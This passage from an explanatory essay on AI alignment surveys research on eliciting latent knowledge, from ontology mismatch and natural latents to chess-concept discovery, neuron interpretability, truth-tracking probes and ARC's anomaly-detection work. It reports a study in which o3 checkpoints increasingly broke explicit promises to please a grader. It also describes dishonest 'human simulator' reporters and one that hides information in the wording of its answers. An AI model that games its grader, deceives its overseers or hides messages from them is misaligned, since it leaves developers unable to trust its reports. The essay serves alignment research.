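ELK can be hard even without ontology mismatch. Whenever the evaluator is reliable in training but unreliable elsewhere, the training labels do not distinguish an honest agent from one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts, whatever concepts the agent uses. This counts against the view that ontology identification accounts for nearly all of ELK's difficulty, but not against the view that a worst-case solution must include it.

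Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on its indifference condition, since a strategy that might produce any optimal agent might produce a dishonest one. Part of Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference is that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either the honest agent or a dishonest one. Their abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can guarantee honesty. But gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others, even when the feedback concerns only behaviour. If developers learned that it reliably finds the honest agent, the theorem would no longer apply, even though the training had not changed. The theorem also does not rule out penalties on a reporter's structure or methods that read a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

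A defender of ontology identification can reply that these remedies are difficult because of the mismatch. If the network stores each shared variable in a recognisable place, the direct translator only has to look up Y. That instruction stays short however large the predictor is, so a penalty on complexity should favour it over a simulation of a human. ARC's counterexample to that penalty depended on a translation that grew longer as the predictor grew.

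Reading the model's internals has a similar limit. If a single neuron records whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can read it once they have ruled out that it records whether a human thinks the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about cases where a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. Interpretability researchers then have to choose between rival interpretations, which is like the problem of selecting between rival reporters during training.

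This reply is persuasive for simple cases, but a network could share all our variables and still store them in a tangled form. Friedl and colleagues also acknowledge that ontology mismatch may make it hard even to define ELK, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

### Errors in the labels

Theorem 5.1 might seem to support the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who put more emphasis than ARC on mistaken labels. Christiano and colleagues describe him as tentatively optimistic about handling mistaken labels in contemporary machine learning. For a sufficiently powerful AI, though, he expected that the best possible explanation of the labels would always include a model of the person who gave them. If that person makes systematic errors, a reporter that models the person will fit the labels better than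 one that gives true answers.

ARC ranks this problem second. Its first reason is that the human simulator can win even when every label is right, so better labels are not enough, and researchers don't yet know what sort of data a working method would need. It also expects any method that favours the honest reporter on perfect data to tolerate a few errors. This follows from the way penalties work. Suppose mistaken labels give the direct translator an extra error of ε, and that the penalties on the human simulator and the translator are Rₛ and Rₜ. With λ as the penalty's weight, training still prefers the translator if

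ε < λ(Rₛ − Rₜ)

If the penalty favours the human simulator, the right-hand side is negative and even perfect labels won't help. If it favours the translator, there is some margin for error, but nobody can tell how large it is before finding the penalty. Theorem 5.1 does not rule out this second case, because it covers only agents that maximise the reward exactly, and a penalty can lead training to an agent that earns slightly less than the maximum.

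ARC also sees many promising ways to reduce errors or make them matter less. Training could penalise an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out how a person might be wrong, so that the person withholds judgement in doubtful cases. But a sophisticated enough AI might make someone doubt anything, and ARC would rely on methods such as debate to prevent that.

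The error rate acceptable to ARC depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, any rate well below one in 10,000 will do, but getting a billion examples without an error would require a rate of around one in a billion. ARC thinks people might achieve even this with enough care, but that taking that much care on every example could be too expensive. It suggests finding the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers to confusing questions, then checking or discarding them.

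One way to reduce the data needed is to let the reporter share parts of the predictor, but the predictor probably already contains a good model of human behaviour, which a human simulator could reuse. Yudkowsky's discussion also stressed this danger. ARC gives it less weight because, even if reuse were prevented, the reporter could still build its own model of humans, which may still be simpler than an honest translation.

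Christiano and colleagues see their disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about which aspect to work on first. They think he was discussing essentially the same counterexample, the human simulator, which they call the central difficulty for both ontology identification and ELK. If the human simulator is central to both problems, its success against so many training methods in ARC's work does not show that differences between human and AI concepts are the main cause.

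### Missing information about values

In early 2022, alignment researchers debated whether a method could ever perform ontology identification automatically from a limited set of labels. The argument against it starts from a method that receives a predictor and some correct yes-or-no labels, all from an "easy set" of cases that people can judge. The method has to produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

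- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Every new "yes" must be correct, so people can add it to the labels and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the remaining cases, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly, including cases far beyond anything people understand. This argument is not a proof that the process would reach that point.

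The author finds such a reporter implausible because people extend their concepts partly according to what they want. When an experienced foreign pilot without a local licence arrived at a paragliding event, the organisers had to decide how to apply their distinction between licensed and unlicensed pilots. The facts allowed several answers, and the organisers chose one that suited their goals. A reporter that extended human concepts correctly without limit would need information about such goals, but its labels came only from objective questions. The author concludes that automatic ontology identification of this kind is probably impossible, although people might still understand a model by studying it piece by piece.

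One objection is that repeated improvements need not lead very far, even if each one adds at least one case. Imagine a program that can judge whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, but only if the essay is simple and under 100,000 characters long. Someone could improve it by having it ignore one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, and so on. Each change brings a few more essays within the limit, and this can continue forever, but the program only gets better at ignoring blank spaces. The author agreed that the argument may need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases.

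Others objected that repetition cannot extract more information than the original labels contain. If the first reporter assigns only 99% probability to a new "yes", treating that answer as a correct label ignores the 1% chance that it is wrong. The author agreed in general, but thought it was an open question how far the original labels could determine the answers in unfamiliar cases.

The most relevant objection for ELK is that a reporter may answer some questions with "ambiguous". An AI could then look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, without deciding what to call a diamond that someone has taken apart and rebuilt. Critics also noticed that the argument starts with cases that have objective answers but ends with cases where the question's meaning is unsettled. ARC's narrow elicitation excludes the unsettled cases, and there still seem to be many clear-cut cases that humans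 cannot label.

The author replied that knowing when to say "ambiguous" also requires knowledge of human values. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all look healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and soon starves. An owner who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules might ask only whether the dog is healthy, and the reporter shouldn't say "yes" just because the organs look normal. But nobody would mind if the robot mirrored a diamond, and moving or rotating the dog would do no harm. The author thinks a reporter could tell these cases apart only by knowing what people value in dogs and diamonds.

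The example is less damaging to narrow elicitation than it first appears. Whether the dog will be able to eat has a clear answer, and a good predictor should forecast that the dog will die within days. An owner who looked that far ahead would reject the plan even if the reporter had no information about the owner's values. The argument is stronger when the harm is too delayed or too subtle for anyone to think of the right question. Subtle manipulation is one such case, and ARC hopes to handle it with a separate method. Failures of this kind could therefore leave alignment unsolved even if narrow ELK succeeded.

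## Evidence from AI systems, and what ARC did next

The answer depends partly on how far AI systems' concepts differ from human ones, and on whether a model that shares a human concept will report on it honestly, or whether people can at least extract its knowledge. Researchers have gathered evidence on both questions since 2021, though mostly from tasks simple enough for people to check the answers.

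### When a translation must exist

De Blanc assumed that two good models of the same reality would resemble each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a weaker version of this is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of observations. They may explain what they see with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. This condition is called mediation:

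P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also meets a redundancy condition, which means that either observation is enough to work out its value:

H(Λᴬ | X₁) = H(Λᴬ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and once someone knows it, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about the details of a distant one.

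The theorem is that Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, its value can be computed from either observation alone. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two observations share, so the value can be computed from his latent too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from each alone, which is the redundancy condition.

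The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The more common side in the first batch can nearly always be inferred from the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

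If Alice is the human and Bob is the predictor, this gives conditions under which a direct translator must exist. But suppose X₁ and X₂ are the footage from two cameras in the SmartVault. An exactly natural latent is a function of either camera's footage, so it has the same value in any two situations with identical footage. If a thief doctors both cameras perfectly, the latent has the same value as when the diamond is safe, which is the human simulator's mistake. Avoiding this requires observations that include something the thief has not altered, and the human and the predictor have to agree on what to expect there. They may well disagree in the cases ARC cares about, where the predictor foresees tampering that people don't.

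The theorem also doesn't show how to find the translation or how long it is. ARC already assumes that a correct translation exists in its counterexample to penalising complexity. Nobody knows how many of the concepts in real models are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that networks converge on similar concepts, such as the success of merging separately trained models, but they don't test any networks. They also note that some sets of observations have no natural latent.

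### Chess concepts that people did not have

Chess is a convenient place to look for foreign concepts, because programs play it better than any person and centuries of chess writing record how people think about it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

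Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so for each position they took the line of play that it chose and an inferior line that it rejected. They then looked for the sparsest v that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step:

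minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines.

The researchers filtered these directions by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on those positions. They kept only the directions it could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of them. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because directions drawn from human games could reconstruct them as well as directions drawn from AlphaZero's games could.

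Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves.

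So at least some concepts that people lack are close enough to human ones for experts to learn from a few examples, even when nobody can name them. For one concept, the researchers struggled to say what the example positions had in common. But the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, because the researchers kept only teachable ones. The learners were also among the best players in the world, and they could check their answers against AlphaZero's moves, while an overseer asking about hidden tampering would have no known answers to check against.

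Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found less comforting results in another chess program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they searched a network of 270 million parameters for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, their best detectors recognised a concept with 80–85% accuracy. By the fifteenth of 18 layers, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. Detectors trained on ordinary chess also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions. Accuracy for knight outposts, for example, fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

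Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's processing becomes more alien as it approaches a move. Their results could also mean that the network drops information it has already used, or stores it in a form that these detectors miss. They examined only one model. The fall in accuracy on Chess960 is more directly relevant to ELK, because a reporter also has to work outside its training conditions.

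### What a single neuron represents

For language models, much of the recent argument is about individual neurons. Many researchers had believed in superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, which would make something like ARC's messy mismatch normal. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

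A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on a related model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers on each pass, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

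These results make the messiest kind of mismatch look less likely in current language models, which is some evidence against ARC's main worry. They don't show that a neuron's function matches a human concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its function is easy to describe but wouldn't answer a question about either hackers or evangelists. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. In *Part 2* of the same work, neurons chosen as detectors of harmful text usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's high-level concepts need not correspond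 to single neurons, even though its computations can be described as economically with neurons as with specially learned features.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token, or piece of text, for error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The growing number resembles ARC's argument that a translation could grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. It does not establish that argument, because a short rule might still pick out the few neurons relevant to a particular question. The post does not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

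All this work also concerns models trained on human writing, which are the most likely to have human concepts. A predictor trained mainly on raw sensor data might have fewer.

### Reading out what a model knows

If a model does share a human concept, researchers can test whether a reporter recovers the truth when the model's answers are false. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when a question included the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it included the name Bob. In one addition task, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's questions if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on questions naming Alice and tested them on questions naming Bob.

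They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, and reported how much of the gap between Bob's unreliable answers and the truth it recovered:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling, set by one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, an AUROC of roughly 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. An unsupervised method, which looks for a quantity that has opposite values for a statement and its negation, recovered only 15% when trained on everyone's questions together.

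This is encouraging because the training data fitted both a probe that tracked the truth and one that tracked the model's upcoming answer, and training in the middle layers usually produced the probe that tracked the truth. But fine-tuning had taught every model to give the right answers as Alice, so the models certainly represented the concepts in human terms. The labels also did not come from people with limited knowledge, so there was no particular reason for training to produce a probe that simulated a person. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions that defeat human experts, because they would have no correct answers to score against.

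Each probe answers one fixed question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in English. These activation oracles are close to ARC's picture of a reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained them on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

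One of their tests uses models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this design as a proof of concept. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, a model follows a coded instruction while concealing it, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from models with secrets, so this is real generalisation, but an overseer still can't rely on an oracle that names the right word one time in five.

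Oracles also have a weakness similar to the human simulator's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can often do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone. The secret-word tests guard against this because their prompts don't contain the secret. For most other questions, though, a good answer doesn't show whether the oracle relied on reconstructed text. An oracle that answers from a reconstruction of what a person would have read will make the same mistakes as that person.

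### Models that follow the grader

The evidence on honesty itself is less reassuring. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, just as ARC's two reporters match the same labels.

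To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise, and counted how often it broke the promise.

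| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, siding with the grader also became more common on average as training continued, while preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend varied in strength between evaluations. The absolute rates are harder to interpret than the differences, because documents about promises seem to make a model more honest in general.

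The model can tell a kept promise from a broken one, and its written reasoning often makes the choice explicit, so the result doesn't depend on an alien ontology. The experiment fits Friedl and colleagues' argument that training can reward dishonesty without any ontology mismatch. It bears less directly on ARC's reporter, which may have no stake in the outcome. Still, if developers trained a reporter in a similar way, they would have some reason to expect it to learn what the grader will accept.

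None of these experiments tests ELK in the worst case. Researchers have to know the truth to score an answer, so they choose concepts people already have and facts people can check or have planted themselves. In ARC's hardest cases, an experimenter could not tell a translator from a simulator, and any number of successes on easy cases cannot rule out a predictor that defeats the method.

### From translation to explanation

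In 2021, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed and about a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest with prizes of up to $50,000 for new ELK strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. No proposal solved the problem. One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that gives a human simulator's answers and hides the useful information in their wording.

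The report influenced how researchers talk about ELK more than it influenced work on ontology identification. Mallen and colleagues describe ELK as a search for patterns in activations that robustly track the truth, and Cywiński and colleagues use the term for eliciting secrets planted in a model. Both uses are reasonable, but they start from concepts that people and models already share.

By the end of 2022, ARC was working on a different approach. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposed checking whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the usual reason, instead of asking it whether the diamond is there. People would start with a set of cases in which they trust that the footage shows a diamond because there is one. ARC would look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. If it forecasts a diamond in a new case, and some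 good explanation of the trusted cases does not cover the new one, the system raises an alarm. Doctored footage should then trigger the alarm even if it is perfect, because the predictor forecasts it for a different reason.

This needs a precise notion of explanation. A formal proof is too demanding for a large network, so Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker standard, the heuristic argument, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). In a heuristic argument, quantities are treated as independent until a connection between them is found. If each of two cameras shows a diamond half the time, the first estimate is that both show one a quarter of the time. If the cameras nearly always agree, both show one almost half the time, and something has to explain the excess. In the trusted cases, the explanation is that there is a diamond in front of both cameras.

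This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition, except that ARC looks at how the predictor produces the connection. Two different mechanisms inside the predictor can produce the same footage, so ARC's method could distinguish cases that a natural latent over the footage cannot.

The approach mostly avoids ontology identification. Nobody has to write down a map from the predictor's variables to human ones, and the alarm works even if people never learn what the predictor's concepts are. However, it can only detect that a diamond appears for an unusual reason. It can't distinguish theft from a harmless new display case, or answer general questions about the vault. Part of the old problem also remains in a different form, because the explanation has to pick out whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond. Christiano illustrated this with the Game of Life, where explaining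 the correlation between distant cells leads to gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler form of anomaly detection on their quirky models. They measured how far each new case departed from the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, which separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But this method measures how statistically unusual a case is without explaining anything. Also, the name "Bob" triggers a mechanism that fine-tuning had put there.

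ARC has since concentrated on the explanations. In a November 2025 progress update, Neyman described a narrower goal of estimating a network's average output by analysing its weights, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, and challenged others to explain the networks completely.
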